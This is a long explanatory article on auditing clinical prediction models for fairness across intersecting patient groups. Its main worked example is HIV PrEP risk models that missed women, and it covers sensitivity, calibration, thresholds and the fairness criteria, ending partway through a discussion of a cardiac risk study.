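# Intersectional fairness evaluation of clinical prediction models: measuring and reporting differences in sensitivity between patient groups

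## What does it mean for a clinical prediction model to be fair to every group?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that they have, or will develop, a condition. Some models are regression equations with a few inputs; others are machine-learning systems that draw on years of entries in an electronic health record (EHR). Hospitals and health systems use these estimates to help decide who gets a scan, a bed or a preventive drug. A fairness audit compares a model's performance between groups of patients. An intersectional audit also compares groups defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women, whereas a simpler audit would assess women and Black patients only as separate groups.

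People run these audits because a model can do well on average and still fail one group almost completely. In 2019, researchers at Kaiser Permanente and Harvard published a model for finding candidates for pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that HIV-negative people take to prevent infection. The Kaiser Permanente Division of Research reported that the model flagged 2.2% of patients, including nearly half of the men who later became infected but none of the 14 women who did. Audits that would catch such a failure are still uncommon. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review of 20 studies in which fewer than a quarter reported any fairness metric.

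### From a score to a flag

A model gives each patient a score R, usually a probability between 0 and 1. To turn scores into decisions, clinic staff choose a threshold t, and the model flags every patient whose score is at least t. A flag triggers an action, such as a referral, a test, or a conversation about PrEP.

Every threshold implies a judgement about harm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery when the estimated risk is 10% or higher. Among women whose risk is exactly 10%, one in ten has cancer, so a surgeon who operates on all of them accepts nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. This only makes sense if the benefit of operating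 on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. In general, using a threshold t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false alarms per case found, or 19 at a threshold of 5% and 1.5 at 40%. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%.

### One table, then two

In an invented population of 10,000 patients, 100 (the cases) will develop some condition over the next few years. A model with a 5% threshold flags 490 people.

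| | Case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 420 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,480 | 9,510 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that are cases, 100/10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags, 70/100, or 70%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate, and one minus sensitivity is the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model does not flag, 9,480/9,900, or 95.8%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are cases, 70/490, or one in seven.

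Sensitivity is the proportion of people who became ill whom the model had flagged, so it depends on outcomes that nobody knows on the day of the prediction. Positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged people who become ill, which, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, is closer to what a doctor with a flagged patient wants to know. A health system that wants to know how many future patients it is missing needs sensitivity.

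Six out of seven flags here are false alarms, despite a specificity near 96%, because the condition is rare. In a validation study of ADNEX, by contrast, 434 of 894 women had malignant tumours. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of those women, along with 164 women whose tumours were benign. Its specificity was only 64%, yet 72% of its flags were correct because nearly half the women had cancer.

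Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is also misleading when the outcome is rare. The invented model has an accuracy of 95.5%, but a rule that flags nobody would have an accuracy of 99% while missing every patient with the outcome.

Now split the same 10,000 people by sex.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
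| Cases flagged | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| False alarms | 408 | 12 | 420 |
| Base rate | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| Specificity | 91.7% | 99.8% | 95.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 99.4% | 95.5% |

The model finds 85% of the men who will fall ill and 10% of the women who will, a sensitivity gap of 75 percentage points. The first table gives no sign of this gap. Specificity and accuracy are actually higher for women, because the model flags very few women and very few women fall ill. Positive predictive value is the same for both groups.

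The overall sensitivity of 70% is an average of the sensitivities for women and men, weighted by each sex's share of the *cases*. Women are half the patients here but a fifth of the cases, so their sensitivity gets a fifth of the weight. If the model had missed every case among women, overall sensitivity would have dropped from 70% to 68%. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give an extreme example in which a system is right about all 90 members of one group and wrong about all 10 members of another, and so has an accuracy of 90%. "Disaggregated evaluation" is their term for reporting performance group by group.

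### Why good ranking and honest probabilities do not settle it

Papers on prediction models usually first report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every ADNEX score by 100, an example suggested by Van Calster and colleagues, would leave it unchanged. But following the model would then mean advising against advanced surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer.

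Calibration would expose that trick. A model is calibrated when its predicted risks agree with what happens, so that among people with a predicted risk of 2%, about 2 in 100 become cases. It seems natural to hope that a model with a high AUC and good calibration in both sexes must also have decent sensitivity in both. It need not. Suppose the invented model gives out only three different scores:

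| Score | Men | Male cases | Women | Female cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 (14.3%) | 476 | 68 | 14 | 2 |
| 4% | 300 | 12 | 450 | 18 |
| Practically 0 | 4,224 | 0 | 4,536 | 0 |

Sensitivity among women is 10%, because 18 of the 20 female cases have a score of 4%, below the 5% threshold. An auditor with only the calibration and AUC figures would conclude that the model serves women very slightly better. Calibration is perfect in every band for both sexes, and the AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.95 for men and 0.96 for women.

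A serious counterargument starts from the clinic's choice of a 5% threshold, which means it is willing to accept up to 19 false alarms for each case found. Flagging the 450 women at 4% risk would find 18 more cases but add 432 false alarms, or 24 per case. Net benefit measures this trade-off by counting the cases correctly flagged and subtracting the false alarms, each weighted by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. The weight here is 1/19. (Papers usually divide the result by the number of patients.) The extra flags would add 18 and subtract 22.7, lowering net benefit by 4.7. By the clinic's stated values, the model is therefore right not to flag these women, and anyone who wants it to find the 18 cases has to argue for different values or a better model.

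Real models show the same dependence on the threshold. *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction* describes a model for women with an AUC of 0.893. It had a sensitivity of 83% with a cut-off that flagged 20% of women, and 42% with a cut-off that flagged 5%. The developers took both cut-offs from statistical formulas, the Youden index and the F1 score. Van Calster and colleagues criticise this practice because they think a threshold should come from medical arguments about harm.

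A model can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every patient, so a sensitivity figure means little without the number of false alarms. This is partly why Van Calster and colleagues centre their recommendations on AUC, a calibration plot and net benefit.

### Four definitions of fairness between groups

*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* describes a fair clinical model as one that performs similarly for different types of patients. "Performs" can mean several things, and each meaning has its own fairness criterion.

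Equal opportunity requires a model to have the same sensitivity in every group. Sensitivity in group a is P(flag | case, group = a), the probability that someone is flagged given that they are a case and belong to group a. The name comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which uses the example that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The same principle applies in medicine, even though becoming a case is a bad outcome and repaying a loan is a good one. People who stand to gain from a favourable decision should have an equal chance of receiving it. The invented model fails this requirement because its sensitivity is 85% in one group and 10% in another.

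Equalized odds, from the same paper, also requires P(flag | not a case, group = a) to be equal across groups. This probability is the false positive rate, or one minus specificity. The invented model fails this condition too, with a rate of 8.3% for men and 0.2% for women. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, work on clinical prediction most often uses one of these two criteria.

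Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same proportion of every group, regardless of outcomes, so that P(flag | group = a) is the same for every a. Hardt and colleagues are critical of it. A model could satisfy it by flagging the men who will have the outcome and an equal percentage of women picked at random. It also rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ between groups. In the invented population, a perfect model would flag 1.6% of men and 0.4% of women, which violates parity.

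Calibration within groups requires that, in every group, a proportion r of the patients with score r are cases, or P(case | score = r, group = a) = r. The invented model meets this requirement. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that doesn't, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score for type 2 diabetes, which understated risk for Black Americans and overstated it for White Americans.

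Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor, calibrated in every group, generally will not have equal sensitivity across groups, because the groups differ in their risks.

### Marginal and intersectional groups

All four definitions leave open what counts as a group. A marginal group is defined by a single attribute, such as women or Black patients, while an intersectional group is defined by a combination of attributes, such as Black women. The term "intersectional" comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) criticised a court's ruling in a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The court refused to let them claim combined race and sex discrimination, and it found no sex discrimination because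 the company had hired women, all of them white, during the years when it hired no Black women.

The arithmetic of an audit can go wrong in the same way. Imagine 200 cases. The model flags 2 of 10 Black women, 34 of 40 Black men, 34 of 40 White women and 88 of 110 White men. Sensitivity is then 72% for women and 81% for men. It is also 72% for Black patients and 81% for White patients. Two separate analyses each find a gap of nine points, which a reader might shrug off, while among Black women the model misses eight cases in ten. (Ten cases are very few, and a single extra hit would move that last figure by ten points.)

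According to Barocas and colleagues, *Gender Shades* found that commercial software that guessed gender from photographs had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall. Examples in medicine are less clear-cut. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts deaths in an American intensive care unit. The model's AUC was similar for men (0.90) and women (0.88). The area under the precision-recall curve, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity over all thresholds, was 0.61 overall, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women.

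Some of that drop may reflect Black patients' lower death rate rather than how well the model ranks patients. The area under the precision-recall curve falls when the outcome is rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients. However, a resampling test found that the model performed significantly better for White patients than for Black patients. It found no significant difference between men and women.

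### When a missed case is the error that counts

*KAISEN* (2026), a proposal for auditing clinical risk models, bases the choice of which measure to put first on the decision that the score informs: who reads it, what action follows, and what harm a missed case or a false alarm does. PrEP, which prevents HIV, is a clear example of a decision where missed cases do more harm. Julia Marcus, a Harvard researcher, said in Healio's *EHRs can help identify potential PrEP candidates* (2019) that the drug is more than 90% effective, and that only 7% of the 1.1 million eligible Americans used it in 2016. If the condition in the invented table were HIV and every flagged patient took the drug, flagging the 18 missed women would have prevented at least 16 infections. A false alarm leads to a conversation and perhaps an unneeded prescription.

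Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, sort the remaining decisions by whether the prediction is "polar", meaning that patients would always prefer to be at one end of it. Someone hoping for a transplant or a place in a disease management programme wants a high score, so unequal sensitivity means that patients in need from one group lose out to those from another. In screening for child abuse or involuntary commitment, people want a low score, so the errors to compare between groups are false positives. Many ordinary medical decisions are not polar. A woman with an ovarian tumour gains nothing from an inaccurate score, because one that is too high exposes her to needless surgery and one that is too low leaves a cancer undertreated. She needs an accurate probability, which makes calibration within groups the natural first check. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework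 for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, focus on calibration in their own method but note that the right metric depends on the clinical use.

A model's category can also depend on how it is used. Clinicians may use a prediction of death in intensive care to give a patient more help, in which case low sensitivity in one group leads to avoidable deaths in that group. They may also use it to help judge whether further treatment is futile, and then the patients in danger are those whose risk the model overstates.

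## How did HIV prevention models come to miss women?

Most people who could benefit from PrEP, which comes as a daily pill or a long-acting injection, do not have it. In 2019, 23% of eligible Americans had a prescription, and 10% of eligible women did, according to *Generalizable pipeline for constructing HIV risk prediction models across electronic health record systems* (2023), by May, Giordano and Gottlieb. *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction*, by Liu and colleagues at the University of Florida, reports that more than 7,000 American women received an HIV diagnosis in 2022, 18% of the national total, and that women make up 7% of PrEP users. *An electronic health record-based strategy to increase PrEP decision-making among cisgender women* (2025) gives their share of users as 8%.

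To prescribe PrEP, a doctor has to find out that a patient is at risk of HIV, which usually means asking about sex and drugs in a short appointment about something else. Many doctors don't ask. The official criteria made at-risk women even harder to identify. Under guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a woman often qualified because of her partner's HIV risk or because she had a sexually transmitted infection. Liu and colleagues point out that she may not know about her partner's risk and that the infection may cause no symptoms.

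Researchers had already written questionnaires that turn a patient's answers into a risk score, though someone still had to ask the questions. *A Review of HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Streamlining Strategies* describes them as tools for men who have sex with men (MSM) and people who inject drugs. Nobody had made one for transgender people or for cisgender women, meaning women whose gender identity matches their sex at birth. Some of the questionnaires also had lower sensitivity for Black MSM than for other MSM.

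An algorithm can use electronic records to score every patient for HIV risk without an interview. Demand for such algorithms was high by 2019, when the US Preventive Services Task Force, which grades preventive treatments, gave PrEP its top grade and urged researchers to develop ways of finding candidates for it. Two American teams published record-based models that year.

### Massachusetts: 150 cases, 30 of them women

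*Development and validation of an automated HIV prediction algorithm to identify candidates* (Krakower, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) used records from 2007 to 2015 for 1,155,966 patients of Atrius Health, a group practice in Massachusetts. Of these patients, 150 received a new HIV diagnosis. Physicians proposed 180 variables that might predict a diagnosis, of which 134 were usable. The team compared 42 candidate algorithms and chose a LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors by shrinking their coefficients to zero. The resulting model kept 23 predictors and had an AUC of 0.86.

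The model also did well among Atrius patients seen later, in 2016 (AUC 0.91), and among patients at Fenway Health, a Boston clinic that specialises in care for sexual and gender minorities (AUC 0.77). The team set the threshold at the point where scores start to climb steeply, which was the 98th percentile. In 2016 that threshold flagged 1.8% of patients and caught 6 of the year's 16 cases. A threshold at the 90th percentile would have caught 15 of the 16 while flagging 9% of patients.

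Krakower and colleagues give no sensitivity for women at any threshold. They could hardly have done so for 2016, because 15 of the 16 cases were men, according to the *Appendix material for "Development and validation of an automated HIV prediction algorithm"*, so sensitivity among women could only have been 0% or 100%. But the development data contained 30 women with new diagnoses, and 28 of the 423 cases at Fenway were not recorded as male, so a rough comparison was possible in those data.

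The team's other test was whether the model gave high scores to patients whom doctors had independently put on PrEP. It did, with an AUC of 0.94 at Atrius. But 87 of the 90 Atrius patients who started PrEP between 2007 and 2015 were men, as were all 128 who started it in 2016, so the model's agreement with doctors was almost entirely about male patients.

The team matched each case with up to 50 uninfected controls of the same sex, so both the cases and the controls were 80% male. Within this sample, knowing a person's sex doesn't help predict whether they are a case. Yet the finished model adds 1.87 to every man's score, the largest coefficient of any yes-or-no variable. Scores are on a logit scale, so this multiplies the odds by e^1.87, or about 6.5. The coefficient probably comes from correcting for the sampling. The team had drawn 0.7% of uninfected men per year and 0.11% of uninfected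 women, a ratio of 6.4, and had to adjust for that difference to get realistic risks.

If that is right, the coefficient only restores the lower average risk of women at Atrius and is not wrong in itself. But a woman then starts with odds 6.5 times lower than a man with an identical record, and other entries have to raise her to the threshold. An old prescription for injected penicillin, the standard treatment for syphilis, adds 1.80 to the log-odds and would bring her almost level with a man who never had one. Only 8 of the 150 cases had such a prescription, and only 6 had a syphilis diagnosis.

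The weight of those other entries came mostly from data on men, who were 120 of the 150 cases. The physicians proposed one variable specifically for women, which combined female sex with any test, diagnosis or treatment for common sexually transmitted infections, but the LASSO dropped it. Atrius did not record the sex of patients' partners, so the team had also included stand-ins for sex between men, such as tests for rectal infections. The LASSO dropped those variables too.

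The team had 134 candidate variables, with about one case per variable and about one female case for every four or five variables. *Electronic Health Record-Based Prediction Models to Inform Decisions about HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis*, which reviewed studies published up to June 2023, found seven models of this kind and rated all seven at high risk of bias, mainly because they had too few cases per variable and might have fitted noise. Krakower and colleagues list the shortage of women among their limitations and suggest building models in populations where more women acquire HIV.

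### Kaiser Permanente: 32 of 69 men, none of 14 women

Marcus and colleagues built the second 2019 model at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, with far more cases. MDedge News' *Harness EHRs to identify PrEP candidates* (2019) reports that they developed it on 3,143,963 members from 2007 to 2014, 701 of whom became cases, and validated it on 606,701 members from 2015 to 2017, 83 of whom became cases. Slightly more than half of the members in each group were women. The model kept 44 of 81 candidate variables, and its AUC in validation was 0.84.

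The team called a patient "high risk" if the predicted chance of an HIV diagnosis within three years was at least 0.2%, and "very high risk" if it was at least 1%. Together the two categories included 13,463 people, 2.2% of the validation group, and 32 of the 83 HIV cases. All 32 were among the 69 men diagnosed, and the model missed all 14 women diagnosed. With only 14 cases, the model's true sensitivity for women could be well above zero, but the result still looks like a failure.

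The model met the standard implied by the team's threshold. A cut-off of 0.2% means accepting up to 499 false alarms for each case found, and the model produced about 420. But HIV was much rarer among the women, at fewer than 5 cases per 100,000. To be flagged, a woman needed a predicted risk more than 40 times the female average, while a man needed less than nine times the male average. The women in the invented example fell below the threshold for the same reason.

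The predictors themselves also favoured men. They included MSM status, prescriptions for erectile dysfunction and a diagnosis of anal warts, along with Black race, living in a postcode with a high HIV rate, depression, and urine tests positive for cocaine or methadone. Contagion's *Prediction Models Using EHR Data Can Identify Potential PrEP Candidates*, a report on an earlier version of the model, shows how much work some of them did:

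| Variables in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.89 |
| All except MSM status | 0.87 |
| All except sexually transmitted infections | 0.90 |
| MSM status only | 0.74 |
| Infections only | 0.61 |
| MSM status and infections only | 0.78 |

MSM status was by far the stronger of the two traditional predictors, and it is "no" for every woman. Infections, which both sexes can have, predicted little better than chance on their own. Removing MSM status from the full model hardly changed the AUC, presumably because other variables contained much of the same information. Removing the one variable that is obviously about men may therefore not make a model less focused on them.

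The earlier version also missed women, with 45 of 68 male cases but none of 13 female cases in its top 1% of scores. Most of these 13 women were probably also among the 14 female cases for the later version, so this result adds little evidence. The investigators concluded that identifying women at risk would take additional variables or other data.

The model would have passed an audit by race alone, even though it identified none of the 14 women who later got HIV. According to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Prediction tool could identify more patients at risk of getting HIV* (2019), the model did well for both Black and White patients, while simpler models more often missed African Americans who later got HIV. But men were 69 of the 83 cases, so comparing results by race mostly meant comparing groups of men.

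Jonathan Volk, the study's senior author, said in the same account that a woman's risk may depend on her partner's risk factors, which her own record does not capture. Krakower and colleagues gave a different explanation, a shortage of women in the data. If Volk is right, the information needed to find these women is mostly missing from their records, and training on more women will not supply it. If the problem is that men dominated the training data, a model built from women's records should do much better, and several groups have since built one.

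### Models built for women

In one early attempt, researchers trained models on the records of 998,787 patients of a medical system in the southern United States. Of these patients, 162 were newly diagnosed with HIV, including 49 women. The model for all patients had an AUC of 0.89, but a women-only version had an AUC of 0.78.

May and colleagues had many more female cases. They used insurance claims from across the United States, which included 16,049 people with HIV, and records from a network of clinics in Houston, which included 1,629. On each dataset, they trained a general model on both sexes and another on women only, then compared their performance among women.

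| Data | Model | Sensitivity among women | Precision among women | AUC among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National claims | General | 36% | 67% | 0.81 |
| National claims | Women only | 72% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Houston clinics | General | 64% | 74% | 0.86 |
| Houston clinics | Women only | 66% | 75% | 0.85 |

In the claims data, training on women alone doubled sensitivity, but the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.80, so the women-only model was no better at ranking women by risk. It almost certainly found more cases because it flagged more women. Lowering the general model's threshold for women might have done just as well and would have been much less work.

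The Houston results fit this reading. Women were 41% of the people with HIV there, compared with 23% in the claims data, and the general model found nearly as many of these women as the women-only model did.

Precision in the claims data went up even though flagging more women would normally lower it, probably because the test samples differed. May and colleagues used equal numbers of controls and people with HIV, and women were 23% of the people with HIV but 55% of the controls. A sample balanced for both sexes together would therefore have had more than two female controls for each female case, while a sample balanced among women would have had one. The lower ratio would inflate the precision of the women-only model.

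Precision would be far below 70% in a clinic, where almost nobody becomes an HIV case. If half the women in the test had HIV, a sensitivity of 72% and a precision of 70% imply that the model wrongly flagged about 31% of the women without it. Kaiser's validation group had roughly 300,000 women, 14 of whom became cases. A model with the same error rates would have correctly flagged about ten of those 14 and wrongly flagged about 93,000 other women.

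May and colleagues also counted everyone with HIV as a case, whatever the stage of infection, provided that the record went back at least a year before the first sign of HIV. This suits one of their aims, to find people who have HIV without knowing it. But it makes their figures a less reliable guide to who might need PrEP, which is only for uninfected people. Someone already living with the virus may have left traces in the record that someone who has yet to acquire it would not.

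A much smaller study shows why the usual signals are of so little use in identifying women at risk of HIV. In *Development of a predictive model for identifying women vulnerable to HIV in Chicago*, Friedman, Shankaran and colleagues (2023) searched the records of 55,736 women tested for HIV at two hospitals. They found 48 new diagnoses, which they checked against the city health department's files, and compared those women with 192 HIV-negative women who had used the same hospitals about as often. Only 2 of the 48 had a recorded diagnosis of chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis in the preceding two years. A model that used infections, the hospital and the number of visits had an AUC of 0.54. Adding age, race, ethnicity, pregnancy, hepatitis C and substance use raised it to 0.74.

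Surprisingly, 18 of the 48 women with HIV (38%) had a recent pregnancy on record, compared with 23% of the HIV-negative women. Friedman and colleagues suggest that pregnancy may be a sign of sex without condoms, and that late pregnancy and the months after birth may make infection more likely. Pregnancy may also partly reflect when infections are discovered, because antenatal care in the United States includes HIV testing and 17 of the 18 pregnancies were on record within six months before the diagnosis. After adjustment for the other variables, pregnancy, hepatitis C and substance use all lost statistical significance. The team calculated the AUC of 0.74 on the same 240 women it used to fit the model, and such figures usually drop in new patients.

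Liu and colleagues built the largest of the models for predicting new diagnoses in women, with 1,458 cases and 33,155 controls from health systems in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Again, almost none of the cases had been diagnosed with another sexually transmitted infection in the year before (4 had chlamydia, 3 had gonorrhoea and 3 had syphilis). The model still had an AUC of 0.893, and it found 83% of cases at its looser cut-off and 42% at its stricter one.

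Eleven of the model's 20 most influential variables described social conditions, many of them features of where a woman lived. These included income inequality, housing costs, access to a car, and the proportion of local people with HIV whose treatment suppressed the virus. Volk's argument helps explain this. A woman's record contains little about her partners, but her address gives some information about the people she is likely to meet. None of the diagnoses the team had chosen with women in mind, such as human papillomavirus infection, ranked among the most influential variables.

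The contribution of the neighbourhood data is less certain. A model with only demographic variables and diagnoses chosen by experts had an AUC of 0.858, and the full model's advantage over it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Age probably contributed a lot to the full model's performance. Cases averaged 44 years old and controls 55, and age, race and ethnicity alone gave an AUC of 0.774. Among the youngest women, where age can help least, the full model's AUC was 0.766, compared with 0.894 among women aged 45 and over.

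Differences by race were smaller. The AUC was 0.854 for Black women, 0.857 for White women and 0.793 for Hispanic women. When the team removed race and ethnicity from the predictors, the AUC rose in every group except Black women, for whom it fell to 0.847. These AUCs do not show what share of Black or Hispanic cases the model finds at either cut-off.

The positive predictive values, 17% at the looser cut-off and 36% at the stricter one, again depend heavily on the sampling. About 4% of the women in the study were cases. If only 1 in 1,000 had been, about one in 70 women flagged at the stricter cut-off would be a case.

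| Model | Women among the cases | AUC | Sensitivity among women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakower and colleagues, development | 30 of 150 | 0.86, both sexes | Not reported |
| Marcus and colleagues, validation | 14 of 83 | 0.84, both sexes | 0%, flagging 2.2% of all patients |
| May and colleagues, claims, general | 3,673 of 16,049 | 0.81, women | 36% |
| May and colleagues, claims, women only | 3,673 | 0.80, women | 72% |
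| Friedman and colleagues | 48 | 0.74, women | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,458 | 0.89, women | 42% flagging 5% of women; 83% flagging 20% |

The rise from 0% to 83% in the last column partly reflects better models, but the later models also flag a much larger share of women. Nobody has published a comparison that shows how much better they are. That would require running an old model and a new one on the same patients, flagging the same number of women with each, and counting the cases among them. The figures do suggest that both explanations for the 2019 failure are partly true. Women's records contain enough information to rank women by risk fairly well, though usually less accurately than men and women together, and the signals that help are mostly not the ones earlier teams looked for.

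*HIV Risk Score and Prediction Model in the United States* (2025) reviewed 18 studies published since 2010 and still found a gap in research on cisgender women and transgender people. Some newer projects use separate models for men and women. In *Estimating Unmet Need for PrEP in France Using National Claims Data and Machine Learning*, presented at the HIV Glasgow conference in November 2026, Tassi, Inchboard and colleagues (2026) described one model for each sex, trained on a database that covers 99% of the French population. They built the models to estimate how many people in France are at high risk, not to alert doctors.

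### What happened when clinics used the flags

A model with good sensitivity prevents infections only if somebody acts on its flags. The best evidence on this by sex comes from Parkland Health, the public health system of Dallas County. From July 2020 its software showed primary care doctors an alert about PrEP whenever they opened the record of a patient who had tested positive for chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis in the previous six months. In April 2022 Parkland extended the alert to patients with a high score from its own HIV prediction model. Romero, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) compared the two periods in *Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis*.

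| | Infection rule only (21 months) | Infection rule plus model (3 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Women with an alert | 421 | 836 |
| Men with an alert | 257 | 830 |
| Women prescribed PrEP | 19 (4.5%) | 6 (0.7%) |
| Men prescribed PrEP | 12 (4.7%) | 5 (0.6%) |

Prescriptions for women rose from about 0.9 to 2 a month, but the increase is based on six women, and Parkland was training its staff in sexual health at the same time. The new rule also produced many more alerts. Doctors did not offer PrEP to 68% of the patients flagged under the old rule and 92% of those flagged under the new one. Within each period, women and men with an alert were about equally likely to get a prescription, so there is no sign that doctors ignored the alerts for women in particular.

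Romero and colleagues write that the new alert still successfully predicted HIV risk among women, but their data cannot show this. Measuring sensitivity requires women who later became cases, and no patient in the new group received an HIV diagnosis during follow-up (two in the old group did). Women received half of the alerts, but a list can be half female and still leave out nearly every woman who will become infected. For example, 62% of the patients flagged by the infection rule in Dallas were women, yet a similar rule would have picked out 2 of the 48 women with new diagnoses in the Chicago study.

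*Decision support trial reflects challenges of expanding HIV prevention*, from the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, describes a randomised trial of the Kaiser model. Volk and colleagues recruited 121 primary care doctors in San Francisco. Between June and November 2021, doctors in one group received a message before each appointment with a patient whose predicted risk was high, and the others practised as usual. Across 5,051 appointments, 6% of patients in the message group began PrEP care, which could mean only a discussion, compared with 4.5% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

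The average combined different results for doctors with and without HIV experience. Among the dozen who already treated people with HIV, patients in the message group began PrEP care at 2.59 times the rate of other patients (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 5.16), according to Physician's Weekly. Among the rest, the ratio was 0.89 (0.59 to 1.35), so the messages made no detectable difference. Volk suggested that doctors without HIV experience may need to know why a patient is at risk before they raise the subject, and the messages did not include that information.

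Kaiser's account gives no results by sex. The trial could not have shown much about women anyway, because its model had flagged none of the women in its validation data who became HIV cases, so their doctors would have had no flag to respond to.

*An electronic health record-based strategy to increase PrEP decision-making among cisgender women* reports two randomised pilots in Chicago that tried to reach women directly, each with 100 participants. The researchers used a simple rule instead of a model, selecting women who had taken several tests for sexually transmitted infections in the past year or had recently tested positive. In the first pilot, women who were shown a leaflet and a video scored 9.4 out of 10 on a test of knowledge about PrEP, against 5.8 for the others. In the second, the researchers sent the same material through the clinic's online portal, with an offer of an appointment.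 Of the women sent it, 64% opened the email and 8% watched the video. Nobody booked an appointment, and nobody in either arm was prescribed PrEP. The selection rule may be part of the problem, because it relied on infections and excluded pregnant women, who stood out in the records Friedman and colleagues examined.

Another option is to ask every patient about her sexual history. *PrEP4Her*, a pilot for Black women at a gynaecology clinic in the southeastern United States, used a universal health questionnaire and counted a woman as a candidate if she had had more than one sex partner or a sexually transmitted infection in the past year. This works even when a woman's record is uninformative, but it brings back the interview that automated flags were meant to replace, and a woman whose only partner has other partners can still be missed. In its newer guidelines, the CDC suggests telling all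 sexually active adults and adolescents about PrEP, whatever their apparent risk.

In April 2025, researchers began a larger trial of automated flags at 16 community health centres from Oakland to Boston. It follows a pilot at three community clinics, which Krakower, Lieberman and colleagues describe in *Implementing an Automated Prediction Model to Improve Prescribing of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis*. In the new trial, clinicians get an alert when a patient's predicted risk passes a preset threshold, along with coaching on PrEP and on how to use the tool, according to BiotechHunter's *Predictive Analytics and Clinical Decision Support to Improve PrEP Prescribing*. The main results are due after July 2029.

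## Why can one threshold work for one group and fail another?

Sensitivity can differ between groups even when the model is not faulty. Suppose a model estimates the risks of 100,000 men and 100,000 women exactly. Each woman is paired with a different man, and her risk is one fifth of his.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the 2,000 people at higher risk | 1% | 0.2% |
| Risk of the other 98,000 | 0.02% | 0.004% |
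| Expected cases | 20 + 19.6 = 39.6 | 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Sensitivity at a 0.5% threshold | 50.5% | 0% |
| Sensitivity if the clinic flags the 2,000 at higher risk | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| People flagged per case found, flagging those 2,000 | 100 | 500 |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated, and the model ranks women by risk as accurately as it ranks men. But the 0.5% threshold lies between the men's two scores and above both of the women's, so the model flags half of the male cases and none of the female cases. Flagging the 2,000 higher-risk women would also find half of the female cases, but it would require five times as many flags per case as for the men. The women in the Kaiser Permanente data had a similar problem.

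### Sensitivity follows from the distribution of risk

For a calibrated model, expected sensitivity is the sum of the risks of the people it flags, divided by the sum of everyone's risks. For the men, that is (2,000 × 1%) / (2,000 × 1% + 98,000 × 0.02%), or 20/39.6. The result depends only on the threshold and on how many people in the group have each level of risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that the average of a group's risk distribution is the group's base rate, and its spread depends on how well the predictors separate future cases from everyone else. Groups with different base rates must have different distributions, so a shared threshold will usually give them different error rates. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A man and a woman who each have a 0.5% risk get the same decision, but the sensitivity for each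 group also depends on how far everyone else's risk is from the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that differences in error rates reflect the shapes of the distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

That conclusion is reassuring only if the model makes good use of the available information. If the women had as many cases as the men, 39.6, but no useful predictors, a calibrated model would give every woman a risk of 0.04%, and the 0.5% threshold would again find none of the cases. Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar point about a bank that scores loan applicants by postcode alone. The scores can be calibrated for every racial group, yet the bank can still reject creditworthy people because they live in poor areas. The AUC distinguishes the two problems, since it is 0.74 when women's risks are merely lower and 0.5 when the model cannot rank women by risk.

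*PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral* (Added, Cesena and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian study of heart disease, resembles the invented example. It tested whether two risk equations could identify people with heavy calcium deposits in their coronary arteries, which show up on a CT scan. Of 3,477 people without known cardiovascular disease, 259 of the 1,574 men and 89 of the 1,903 women had such deposits.

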